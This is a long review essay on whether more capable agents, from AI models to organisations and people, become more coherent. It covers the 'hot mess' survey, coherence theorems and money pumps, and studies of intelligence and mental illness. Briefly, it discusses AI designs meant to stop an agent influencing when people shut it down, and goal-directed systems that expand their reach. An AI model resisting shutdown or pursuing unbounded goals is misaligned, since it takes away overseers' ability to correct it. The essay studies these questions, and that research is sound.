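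The choice of entities may also have produced part of the pattern. Another reader pointed out that selecting for fame can make unrelated qualities look negatively related. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated, and that organisations divide equally into four groups: those with both qualities, those with only intelligence, those with only coherence and those with neither. If organisations with neither quality stay obscure, a list of famous organisations will draw on the other three groups. Half of the intelligent organisations on that list will be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known models and people, and a volunteer listing institutions would naturally think of famous ones. This objection applies less to the list of organisms, though their aims are the hardest to understand.

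The evidence about people is especially thin. The volunteer who listed the people was uncomfortable naming anyone widely regarded as unusually stupid, so the list ranged only from about average intelligence upwards. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the negative relationship also holds for humans, but the reader who examined the data thought the human rankings alone gave the theory little support.

### Sohl-Dickstein's caveats and proposed tests

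Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the relationship could reverse at some level of intelligence. Sufficiently clever entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, and he wonders whether people do this when they form organisations with a mission. This is close to Omohundro's argument about self-repair. If both are right, coherence falls as intelligence rises, until some point after which it rises too. The survey can't show where that point is, because it included nothing more intelligent than existing people and institutions. He suggests watching whether intelligence and coherence begin to rise together in AI systems, which would be a warning sign.

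Like the LessWrong commenter who multiplied intelligence by coherence, he allows that a more intelligent entity might be less coherent and still achieve more.

His proposals for better research would fix many of the survey's flaws. They include recruiting a wider range of raters, varying the definition of coherence to see whether the result changes, and asking raters to compare two entities at a time ("Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?") instead of sorting 60. Better still, researchers could replace opinions with measurements. To measure intelligence, they could use IQ in people, brain size relative to body size in other animals, and parameter count or training compute in AI models.

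Coherence is harder to measure. For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein suggests testing whether performance survives small changes to the task, which is a form of run-to-run consistency. He also suggests choosing a scarce resource and calculating what share of it goes to activities unrelated to an animal's survival and reproduction or an organisation's mission. If 15 of a charity's 100 employees work on projects that don't serve its mission, its incoherence by this measure is 15%. The result would depend on awkward decisions, such as whether fundraising serves the mission or whether an animal's play helps it survive. This measure also differs from the test for AI models, so the two results could not be compared directly.

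### Networks as dynamical systems

In 2026 Hägele and colleagues added a more theoretical argument, though they acknowledged that they had not investigated the mechanism. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model is one, because each token it writes changes the text from which it produces the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose changes all serve to reduce one fixed quantity, called a loss. Hägele and colleagues say that such optimisers are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". Roughly, this means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as an infinitely fine dart has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

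A simple case shows where the claim comes from. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a system's state and change at these rates:

dx/dt = px + qy

dy/dt = rx + sy

The system follows the steepest path down some fixed loss only if q and r are exactly equal. If someone picks the four coefficients at random from a continuous range, the probability that q equals r is zero. A similar system described by 10 numbers would need 45 such equalities, and one described by 100 would need 4,950. Hägele and colleagues argue that larger models with broader abilities have more possible states and actions, which makes the constraint harder to meet. They add in an accompanying blog post that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

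However, the conclusion depends on how strictly we define an optimiser. If p and s are −1, q is 1 and r is −1, then q and r differ, so the system doesn't follow the steepest path down any loss. Yet it spirals in towards x = 0, y = 0 from every starting point, getting closer all the time, and it would still do so if all four coefficients changed slightly. Systems that make steady but imperfect progress towards a target are therefore not measure zero in this simple case. As Grace pointed out, every real agent falls short of perfect optimisation, so the rarity of perfect optimisers is little evidence of whether AI systems will pursue goals well enough to matter.

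RobertM made a different objection by quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. According to the reply, almost every interesting property is measure zero, meaning that almost none of all possible systems have it. This includes the ability to write grammatical English or do arithmetic, yet language models can do both. Developers use training to push models towards useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random, so the proportion of possible systems that have a property is a poor guide to what training will produce.

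Sohl-Dickstein answered that this "is correct, and is the point". In his view, coherent optimisation takes hard work, like every other useful property. RobertM had already observed that AI companies are doing that work by trying to build systems that solve difficult problems reliably over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are working to reduce total error, not to change the proportions that come from bias and variance. He expects smarter models to become better at what they were trained to do, and thinks the open question is what their remaining failures will look like.

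That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument much weaker. If coherence takes work, then whether a model becomes more coherent as it grows more capable may depend on how much of that work it receives. Getting a model to pursue the intended goal also takes work, so we can't infer from the rarity of optimisers whether a model will learn to optimise before it learns the right goal. Hägele and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which of the two will prove more robust.

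Their other theoretical point is easier to test. Random errors tend to accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them. If each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100. If the system halves its accumulated deviation before each new step, the variance never rises above about 1.33. Correction can be difficult in the real world, where many actions are irreversible. More capable systems will probably attempt longer tasks, but they may also be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Whether their behaviour becomes more erratic depends on whether the length of their tasks grows faster than their ability to correct errors. That has to be measured, and Hägele and colleagues began to do so by having AI models repeat the same tasks many times.

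## The view that capability alone decides neither

On the third view, an agent is coherent in whatever ways its design, training or evolution made it coherent, and we learn little more from knowing how capable it is. Much of the case for this view is criticism of the economic argument for the first view. Most of the critics accept that capable agents face some pressure to remove their contradictions, but deny that any theorem guarantees that such agents will become coherent.

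### A utility function for any behaviour

According to the economic argument, a very capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that such an agent would probably look this way to us, but he objects that we can't infer anything from this about what the agent will do.

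Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Its program is a fixed list of twitches, starting with left, right, right. To construct a utility function for the robot, Shah's method gives it one point whenever it does what its program makes it do. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, then:

U(h, a) = 1 if the program produces a after h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

Of the eight possible sequences for the first three twitches, left-right-right scores 3 and the others score 2 or less, so the robot gets the maximum. But if the robot might break down, a real maximiser could give up a point now to protect itself and score more later. We can rule this out by giving the robot no further points once it departs from its program. The same method works for any behaviour, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense.

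The method works because the function scores whole histories, not just the final state. The owner of painting A who pays $3 to get it back wastes money if they care only about which painting they own and how much money they have, but if they enjoy having each painting for a while, they have bought what they wanted. Grace makes the same point in an essay for AI Impacts. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

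The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, since most of its axioms are about gambles and Shah's construction involves none, because the robot's program determines everything it does. But it restricts behaviour only once we have decided what counts as an outcome, and that decision doesn't come from the mathematics.

Yudkowsky replies that reinforcement learning usually grades results, so a system that went round in circles would score badly, and training would remove any preference for circular histories. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The reason to expect goals is now that developers reward results, and a system trained differently might not have any. Shah's objection is compatible with this, because he disputed only the inference from intelligence to goals. He treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

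*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it overlooks usefulness. A system will look goal-directed if it is useful to model it as a utility maximiser. The model is useless for the twitching robot because we can't write down the utility function until we have the full list of twitches. For a chess program, "it wants to win" helps us predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before. So the claim that matters for AI risk is that capable agents will have fairly simple utility functions, and the theorems don't cover simplicity.

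Even a simple utility function can cover more than results. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that an agent can also have preferences about its own actions, and argues that this makes useful safety properties possible. For example, a trading system might care both about making a profit and about never lying to get it.

### Gaps in preferences

Shah's objection doesn't challenge the axioms, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges one of them, completeness, in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Wald's theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

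An agent with complete preferences can compare any two options, even if it is sometimes indifferent between them. An agent that can't compare two options has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A small bonus distinguishes a gap from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make them choose it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this person's preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number, and the egg with the dollar would then score higher than the album.

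Gaps in an agent's preferences can seem to expose it to a sure loss. Suppose an agent has the egg and $1. It prefers the egg and $1 to the egg alone, but it has no preference between the album and either of those options.

1. A dealer offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The agent has nothing against this, so it may accept.
2. The dealer offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent has nothing against this either, so it may accept again.

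The agent now has the egg and has lost $1 for nothing. Thornley's solution is that the agent should never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down "egg and $1" when it made the first trade, so it must keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

The rule doesn't force a bad choice on an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y and leaves Z, which would be a problem if Z were worse still. But then both options would be worse than X, and an agent that saw this coming would have kept X. The proof assumes that the agent's definite preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from the later ones. An agent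 without that knowledge or ability may still lose money, but Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance or poor reasoning, not to the gaps in its preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so options it has already given up don't matter. On this principle, accepting the egg at the second trade is fine, so if the two trades together are irrational, the mistake must be in the first. Gustafsson uses this to construct a series of trades in which an agent with gaps in its preferences is forced to lose.

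Thornley answers that Gustafsson is discussing what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what AI systems will do. A system that can remember what it turned down can protect itself without acting against its own preferences, so we have no reason to expect it to ignore the past. I think this answer succeeds against the claim that capable agents *must* have complete preferences, but it depends on memory. An assistant that keeps no record of earlier conversations couldn't follow the rule from one to the next.

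Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can miss out on gains. It might try to stay safe by swapping only for things it definitely prefers. But if it has the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and $1, it will refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar. Regular opportunities like this would give it a reason to decide how much the album is worth to it. Thornley's agent avoids the problem by looking ahead, but a less far-sighted one might gradually fill those gaps.

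Other critics think completeness is a reasonable assumption because it is hard to imagine a powerful, useful system without it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) describes a proposed design that would leave it out on purpose. The agents would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent ranks the possible outcomes of an early shutdown, and separately those of a late one, but has no preference between any early shutdown and any late one. The design is meant to let the agent work well for as long as it runs without trying to influence when people switch it off. If developers can make very capable agents like this, preference coherence will be partly a design choice.

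### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Even if gaps led to losses, we would still need a reason to think that advanced AI will avoid those losses. The philosopher Adam Bales examines that step in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but he thinks the broader argument fails elsewhere.

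One problem is that nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. Suppose an AI system regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and also to remove a risk of 0.01% or one in a trillion. No utility function with finite values can describe these preferences. But the system removes a risk with each penny, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss.

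A larger problem is that competition doesn't reliably remove exploitable preferences. Bales gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of three directors can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even when every director's own preferences are consistent. Companies have long faced fierce competition, and many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

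Bales expects AI developers to face similar trade-offs. A contradiction does no harm until something exploits it, and a person would have to know about it and be able to offer the right trades to do so. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an AI system from someone who takes its money by lying to it or threatening it. Removing every contradiction takes effort that could go into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. It also takes computation. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, so any practical system has to simplify.

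Omohundro's idea of self-repair faces another problem. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its own successor. It could break the cycle by giving the successor a preference for A over C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would consider a change for the worse. Reversing either of the other two preferences has a similar drawback. The system might still accept one of these changes to stop losing money, but it would have to weigh the drawback against the money it would otherwise lose.

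The best reply is that contradictions waste resources even when nobody exploits them, as when inconsistent spending by Yudkowsky's hospital administrator loses lives. Bales accepts that events can cause such losses, but thinks this is a reason to remove only the contradictions that are likely to come up. He finds a weaker claim plausible, that the work of making AI capable will push it *towards* maximising expected utility, mainly in common situations and where the risk of exploitation is serious. This is close to what Yudkowsky expects, since he doesn't predict perfect coherence either. They differ mostly over how close capable systems will get to it.

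### Pressure on weak goals

Grace takes a similar middle position in reply to Shah, holding that coherence arguments don't prove that an agent will be goal-directed but do imply a force in that direction. AI Impacts adds the condition that the agent must already be at least slightly goal-directed.

Suppose a household assistant has vague preferences for a warm house and low bills. In the morning it spends $5 to warm an empty room, and in the evening it refuses to spend $1 to warm an occupied one. If it notices the inconsistency, it can get more warmth for less money by applying one standard all day. Its behaviour will then look more like the pursuit of a goal. The twitching robot has no such reason to change, because it has no preferences that its twitching could frustrate.

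It is harder to say how far this force will take an agent, or even in which direction, because an agent whose values contradict each other can find reasons in them to become less coherent as well as more. In practice, people with a few inconsistent preferences don't treat everything as equally good, and they can usually tell whether a change would fix an inconsistency or make it worse. But anyone extending this to unfamiliar kinds of mind would have to explain why it should hold for them too.

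The pressure towards coherent preferences also weakens as contradictions disappear. Once the household assistant trades warmth against other things consistently, coherence gives it no further reason to change. It has hardly moved along Grace's range from the ordinary thermostat to the system that builds a mining empire. To move further it would need a much stronger desire for warmth, which removing contradictions doesn't create. So the pressure could be strong and still produce mostly systems with modest, mixed aims.

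### Relative and absolute coherence

Distinguishing relative from absolute coherence, as in the 2026 discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, is one way to reconcile the first two views. Relative coherence is how well a mind uses its parts compared with how well it could use them, and absolute coherence is how much it can bring together to pursue a goal.

Relative coherence can fall while absolute coherence rises by a much larger factor. If a start-up grows from ten employees to 100,000 while its relative coherence falls from 90% to 30%, it goes from doing the work of nine perfectly coordinated people to doing the work of 30,000, so its absolute coherence rises more than 3,000-fold. The larger company might waste money because one department sells used laptops for $200 each while another buys the same model for $600. In a company of ten, everyone would know about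 this and nobody would tolerate it.

The participant who suggested the two terms sees the same pattern in people. An infant can do perhaps five things, and does them mostly to get food and sleep. An adult might take up acrobatics without connecting it to anything else in their life. Another participant distinguished parts that work against each other from parts that don't help each other yet. The second problem is less serious, and we should expect plenty of it in any mind that learns quickly.

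So the first two views can both be right. Training on long tasks may give AI systems more absolute coherence, as the first view predicts, while their growing range of abilities leaves more of their potential unused, as the second predicts.

However, the distinction doesn't remove the whole disagreement, because Omohundro and Sohl-Dickstein still make opposite predictions about relative coherence. Omohundro's self-improving system looks for internal waste and eliminates it, so its relative coherence should rise too. Sohl-Dickstein expects conflicts within a mind to become harder to avoid as it grows more complex. A participant in the discussion suggested that the result depends partly on the agent's goals. A capable agent with limited aims may do better to pursue them despite some internal disorder, while one with unlimited aims has more reason to put itself in order first, since that would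 help it pursue them later.

### What this view predicts

If coherence depends on selection and training, it should rise where they reward it and stay roughly flat elsewhere. The prediction differs for each sense of coherence.

| Sense of coherence | What training rewards | Prediction as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Goal persistence | Finishing long tasks | Rises on tasks like those in training |
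| Run-to-run consistency | Right answers, where there is only one | Rises for such questions, flat for open-ended requests |
| Preference coherence | Good trade-offs, where they affect the result | Rises for those trade-offs, flat for choices that nobody scores |
| Error-incoherence | Lower total error, whatever its source | No fixed direction |

Training may even reward inconsistency. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, and a player who always makes the same move will lose to anyone who notices. A participant in the 2026 discussion who uses language models for creative writing considers their lack of variety a serious problem. Fixing it would make a model more useful and less consistent from run to run.

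The clearest test would compare two equally capable models that had different training. If only one had practised long tasks, it should keep to a goal better than the other, but the two should be about equally consistent in areas neither had practised. It would count against this view if coherence rose with capability even where nothing had rewarded it, or fell where training had plainly rewarded it. Researchers would need to decide in advance where training had rewarded coherence, because otherwise a supporter could explain away any unexpected rise by saying that training must have rewarded it indirectly.

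Goal persistence in commercial models is poor evidence for deciding between the first view and this one. As another participant pointed out, a system could in principle become very good at familiar problems without learning to combine their solutions to solve new ones, and it would then do badly on long tasks. But AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems that can do long tasks, so newer models should keep to their goals for longer on either view. Choices and answers that developers have had no reason to make consistent are better evidence.

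## Intelligence and mental illness in people

People are Sohl-Dickstein's main example of creatures that are intelligent but incoherent. In *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023) find that research mostly contradicts the belief that gifted children are more anxious than other children. In one large study they reviewed, 584 young people with an IQ of at least 130 scored lower for anxiety than a comparison group of 4,923. Many people nevertheless believe that the cleverest people are also the least stable. In a French survey of a Facebook group about giftedness, which the review describes, 96% of the adults who replied thought that gifted children were more anxious than others.

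Intelligence test (IQ) scores are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About 2% of people score 130 or more, two standard deviations above average. The evidence on mental illness among adults in this group conflicts, largely because researchers have found these adults in different ways.

### The Mensa survey

Mensa is a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an approved intelligence test. For *High intelligence* (2018), Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues asked American members which disorders they had, and whether a professional had diagnosed each one or they only suspected it. They analysed 3,715 replies and compared them with rates from national surveys, because they had no comparison group of their own.

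| Condition | Mensa members with a diagnosis | National rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mood disorder | 26.8% | 9.5% | 2.82 |
| Depressive disorders | 25.8% | 6.7% | 3.85 |
| Bipolar disorder | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.28 |
| Generalised anxiety | 17.8% | 3.1% | 5.74 |
| Social anxiety | 6.1% | 6.8% | 0.90 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.30 |
| Attention deficit disorders | 7.4% | 4.1% | 1.80 |
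| Autism spectrum disorders | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.20 |

The risk ratio is the members' rate divided by the national rate. Most of these ratios are well above 1, and they are higher when suspected disorders are included. Social anxiety is the exception among the diagnoses, though its difference from the national rate could be due to chance.

The two columns measure slightly different things. The national figure for depression counts people who had a major depressive episode within a year. A Mensa member might report depression as a current condition because of a diagnosis made many years ago, even if they had no episode in the past year. This difference alone could make the members look less healthy than the public.

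### How a club can create a link

Recruiting from a club causes a bigger problem. Suppose 10% of people at every level of intelligence have a mood disorder, so the two are unrelated. In a town of 100,000, 2,000 people are intelligent enough to join a high-IQ club. Among them, 15% of those with a disorder join, but only 5% of those without one. When the club sends out a health survey, 40% of the members with a disorder reply, but only 20% of the others.

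| Group | With a mood disorder | Without one | Share with a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else in the town | 9,800 | 88,200 | 10% |
| People intelligent enough to join | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Members of the club | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Members who answer the survey | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The survey finds mood disorders at four times the normal rate, although they are unrelated to intelligence. A quarter of the members replied, close to the 20–25% response rate in the American survey.

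The example shows only that selection could produce figures like Mensa's, but there are reasons to think that selection contributed to them. Mensa admits only people who have taken an IQ test. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, point out that children often take one because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem with their behaviour. Some adults take one because they recognise in themselves traits that people associate with a high IQ.

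*Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* (Fries, Baudson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the survey with 615 Mensa members in five European countries. Diagnosed depression was again much more common than in the general population (17.1% against 3.9%), and so was generalised anxiety (7.6% against 2.0%). Bipolar disorder was about equally common in both groups (about 1%), and attention deficit disorders were slightly rarer among members. This survey has the same bias as the earlier one because it also sampled Mensa members, and Fries and colleagues say that membership, rather than intelligence, may explain their results.

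Their figures also show the risk of taking a comparison group from another survey. Only 11% of members reported diagnosed back pain, compared with a population rate of 46%. High intelligence is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of back pain, so the surveys probably measured different things.

### Larger samples and better comparisons

Williams and colleagues avoided both problems by using the UK Biobank, a research database of more than 500,000 volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. The volunteers had taken short cognitive tests as part of a general health study, and 261,701 of them had results good enough to estimate their general intelligence. The main comparison was between 16,137 people more than two standard deviations above the UK average and 236,273 people within two standard deviations of it. (The researchers analysed a third group, with very low scores, separately.)

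The high group had lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 0.67) and general anxiety (odds ratio 0.69). If 10% of the average group had general anxiety, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 7% of the high group did. The groups did not differ significantly in any other mental disorder, including depression. The high group was also slightly less neurotic and felt less isolated.

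People in the high group had 13% higher odds of an allergy and 93% higher odds of being short-sighted. They were also more likely to have tried cannabis and to prefer evenings to mornings. The study found no mental disorder that was more common in this group.

Volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier than average, which could hide a link between intelligence and mental illness, just as recruiting from a club can create one. If illness kept very intelligent people from volunteering more than it kept others away, the high-intelligence group would look healthier than it really is. Williams and colleagues think this bias shouldn't affect their comparison because they used the same criteria for each group, but identical criteria don't correct for differences in who volunteered. They also had too few cases of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia to draw conclusions about either.

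*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) used records of 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s. The army tested the cognitive ability of nearly all men at about 18, so the study did not have to rely on volunteers. It compared their scores with the diagnoses their doctors recorded when they were 36 to 40. In the lowest of nine ability bands, 30% had a mental disorder, compared with 10% in the highest, which covers roughly the top 4%. No disorder clearly became more common in the highest bands.

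Each step up the scale, worth 7.5 IQ points, multiplied the odds of having any diagnosis by about 0.84. Eight steps multiplied the odds by about 0.25 (0.84⁸), which would lower a 30% risk to about 10%. Between brothers, each step multiplied the odds by 0.90, so family background explains only part of the pattern.

This is the best evidence on the general question, but it covers only men and misses anyone who didn't see a doctor. Early mental illness may also have lowered some of the test scores. The top band includes the highest-scoring 4%, so we can't learn much from it about the one person in a thousand with an exceptionally high IQ.

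Schizophrenia follows the same pattern. It can involve delusions and hallucinations, so it is closer than anxiety to the popular idea of madness. Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016) followed 1,800,643 Swedish adolescents and found that those who did better at school were less likely to develop schizophrenia, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 on a standardised scale of achievement. A hazard ratio compares how quickly new cases appear, and a value below 1 means a lower risk.

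### Bipolar disorder

The strongest exception is bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of abnormally high mood and energy, usually alternating with depression. The high periods are called mania when severe and hypomania when milder.

*Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder* (MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues, 2010) linked the grades of more than 700,000 Swedish school-leavers to hospital records up to an average age of 26. Pupils with grades more than two standard deviations above average were 3.79 times as likely as average pupils to be admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 6.82). Pupils with very poor grades had 1.86 times the risk of average pupils.

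The result for the best pupils rests on 12 cases and seems to come entirely from boys. Early hypomania may also explain part of it, because it can give people unusual stamina and concentration, which might raise their grades before anyone notices that they are ill. When MacCabe and colleagues left out people who became ill within three years of their exams, the ratio for top pupils fell to 1.35, with an interval from 0.43 to 4.28. So few cases remained that this is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

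School grades also depend on much besides intelligence, such as diligence and memory. The Dunedin birth cohort, a long-running study of about 1,000 children in New Zealand, measured IQ directly. The children who later developed mania had higher childhood IQs than the rest, but there were only eight of them. Lower childhood IQ was linked to later schizophrenia, depression and anxiety.

Gale, Batty and colleagues (2013), in *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?*, compared the army intelligence test results of 1,049,607 Swedish men with their hospital records over an average of 22.6 years afterwards. Of these men, 3,174 were admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder, and the risk fell steadily as intelligence rose.

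The researchers found a higher risk among the men with the highest IQs only for "pure" bipolar disorder, meaning cases with no other psychiatric diagnosis except, in some analyses, another mood disorder. The strictest definition included 817 men. Compared with men of average IQ, those with the highest IQs had a 24% greater risk and those with the lowest a 56% greater risk. Men with the highest verbal scores had a 60% greater risk.

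This finding may have more to do with the other diagnoses than with bipolar disorder. Suppose that 30 in 10,000 men of average intelligence have bipolar disorder and 30% of them have no other diagnosis, which makes 9 pure cases. Suppose also that 24 in 10,000 of the most intelligent men have it and 45% of them have no other diagnosis, which makes 10.8 pure cases. Pure bipolar disorder would then be 20% more common in the intelligent group, even though bipolar disorder as a whole would be 20% rarer. Gale and colleagues did find that highly intelligent men were less likely to have bipolar disorder together with another diagnosis.

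*Childhood IQ and risk of bipolar disorder in adulthood* (Smith, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) compared the IQs of 1,881 British children at age eight with their answers, at 22 or 23, to a questionnaire about periods of high mood, energy and activity. The correlation was 0.159, so IQ accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in these manic features. People with an IQ of 130 or more scored about two points higher than average on a 100-point scale. The study didn't count diagnoses of bipolar disorder, which many people with manic features never develop.

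A Finnish study doesn't support the Swedish result on grades. *School performance and later diagnoses of nonaffective psychoses, bipolar disorder, and depression* (Gyllenberg, Ristikari and colleagues, 2022) followed 50,508 people born in 1987 until they were about 28, and included outpatients as well as people admitted to hospital.

| Study and grades | People | Bipolar cases | Cases per 10,000 |
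|---|---|---|---|
| MacCabe and colleagues, highest | 9,427 | 12 | 13 |
| MacCabe and colleagues, average | 461,628 | 160 | 3 |
| MacCabe and colleagues, lowest | 20,517 | 13 | 6 |
| Gyllenberg and colleagues, highest | 2,886 | 24 | 85 |
| Gyllenberg and colleagues, average | 17,640 | 177 | 102 |
| Gyllenberg and colleagues, lowest | 3,934 | 45 | 116 |

The Finnish rates are much higher partly because they include milder cases. At the relative risk found in the Swedish study, the best Finnish pupils would have had about 110 cases instead of 24. But the Finnish top group was broader, starting at 1.5 standard deviations above average, so a sharp rise among the very best pupils could be hard to see. Even so, given the two studies together, high ability in general is unlikely to have a large effect. In the Norwegian data, the risk of bipolar disorder also fell slightly with ability, though much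 less clearly than the risk of other disorders.

The table also shows that a large relative risk can mean little for one person. In Sweden, a nearly fourfold risk amounted to about nine extra cases per 10,000 top pupils, and 9,415 of the 9,427 never went into hospital with the disorder during the study. The 24% increase that Gale and colleagues found for pure bipolar disorder amounts to about two extra cases per 10,000 men.

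The share of people with bipolar disorder is larger when it is measured over a longer period and includes milder cases. In *Somatic morbidity in bipolar disorders* (2026), 0.8% of a cohort of almost eight million people met the criteria. Even multiplied by the highest estimate, 3.79, that gives the most able people a risk of about 3%.

### Creativity, families and genes

The idea of the mad genius is often about artists, but creativity isn't the same as intelligence. Kyaga and colleagues used Swedish population registers to study occupations. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, people with bipolar disorder were more likely than the general population to work in creative professions, and so were their healthy siblings. The result for siblings suggests something that runs in these families, not the illness itself, draws people to creative work.

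According to National Elf Service's *Bipolar disorder and leadership*, a similar study found that the siblings of people with bipolar disorder were more likely than others to hold executive and political posts, but people with the disorder were less likely to. It seems that the family's other traits help people in these careers, but the illness makes such careers harder.

The Finnish school study also suggests a link between creativity and mental illness. Of the pupils with the highest art grades, 2.0% later had a psychotic disorder not linked to mood, compared with 1.35% of those with average grades. However, pupils with the highest mathematics grades had lower rates of psychosis, bipolar disorder and depression than those with average grades. A link between creative talent and illness is therefore weak evidence about how illness relates to general problem-solving skill.

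Family studies of bipolar disorder have had conflicting results about the role of intelligence. In a Swedish twin study that Smith and colleagues describe, the healthy twins of people with bipolar disorder did better than other people on tests of verbal learning and fluency. Gale and colleagues cite a family study in which people with a greater genetic risk of the disorder had poorer memory and slower thinking. Both findings could be right if the genes involved help with language and harm other abilities, but then those genes wouldn't raise capability in general.

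There is better genetic evidence of a positive link between autism and intelligence. Karpinski and colleagues describe a study of 9,863 people from the general population in which those who carried more of the common genetic variants linked to autism tended to score higher on cognitive tests. However, autism is a developmental condition rather than a form of psychological instability such as a mood disorder or psychosis.

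Recent work hasn't settled whether bipolar disorder is an exception. The review *Impact of cognitive reserve on bipolar disorder* (2024) concludes that a high IQ before the illness is associated with its onset, and cites a birth cohort followed for 32 years. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the data on the million Swedish men, whose overall risk fell as IQ rose. *Risk for psychiatric and substance use disorders as a function of transitions in Sweden's public educational system* (2023) reports that, among almost two million young people, school performance and a measure of family genetic potential for education both predicted later disorders, but in patterns that differed by diagnosis.

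### From illness to incoherence

The most able Norwegian men had a third as much mental illness as the least able. This and most of the other evidence here would count against the hot mess theory only if mental illness were a form of incoherence, and a mood disorder does not make someone's goals contradict each other. Someone with depression who turns down every invitation may be choosing consistently, because they expect to enjoy none of them.

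Bipolar disorder comes closer to incoherence because it can seriously disrupt a person's ability to stick to goals. Someone might leave a secure job during a manic episode to start a company, then abandon the company and want the job back a few months later. But a count of diagnoses doesn't measure how often people abandon their goals, and most people who do so have no mental illness. Bipolar disorder affects about 1% of people, so even a much higher rate among the very intelligent couldn't explain the everyday self-sabotage that Sohl-Dickstein sees in humans generally.

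The Norwegian results also don't support the view that more capable minds become more coherent, because only tests of people's choices could show whether intelligent men contradict themselves less.

### Whether the causes could apply to machines

A finding about human brains is evidence about AI only if its cause would operate in both. The proposed causes of a positive link between intelligence and mental illness mostly depend on human biology. Karpinski and colleagues suggest that intelligent people react more strongly to their surroundings and worry more, and that the resulting stress disturbs the immune system, which AI models don't have. Fries and colleagues found little sign of this immune disturbance in Mensa members, who had no significant excess of diagnosed asthma, allergies or autoimmune disease.

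Another proposal is an evolutionary trade-off. The University of Glasgow's *Scientists discover link between childhood IQ and bipolar disorder* (2015) suggests that serious mood disorders may be a drawback that came with human intelligence, creativity and verbal skill. Genes that help most of the people who carry them could spread even if they made a few people ill. Training could in principle do something similar by strengthening a feature of a model that usually helps but occasionally causes erratic behaviour. This argument shows only that such side effects are possible, not which abilities would have them or whether they would get worse as a model improved.

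The reasons researchers give for better mental health among intelligent people also concern human circumstances. Nordmo and colleagues mention the stress of underachievement, badly paid work, poor neighbourhoods and inadequate treatment. Williams and colleagues found that highly intelligent people had experienced less trauma, which may partly explain their lower rate of post-traumatic stress disorder. None of this gives us a reason to expect a more capable AI model to be more stable.

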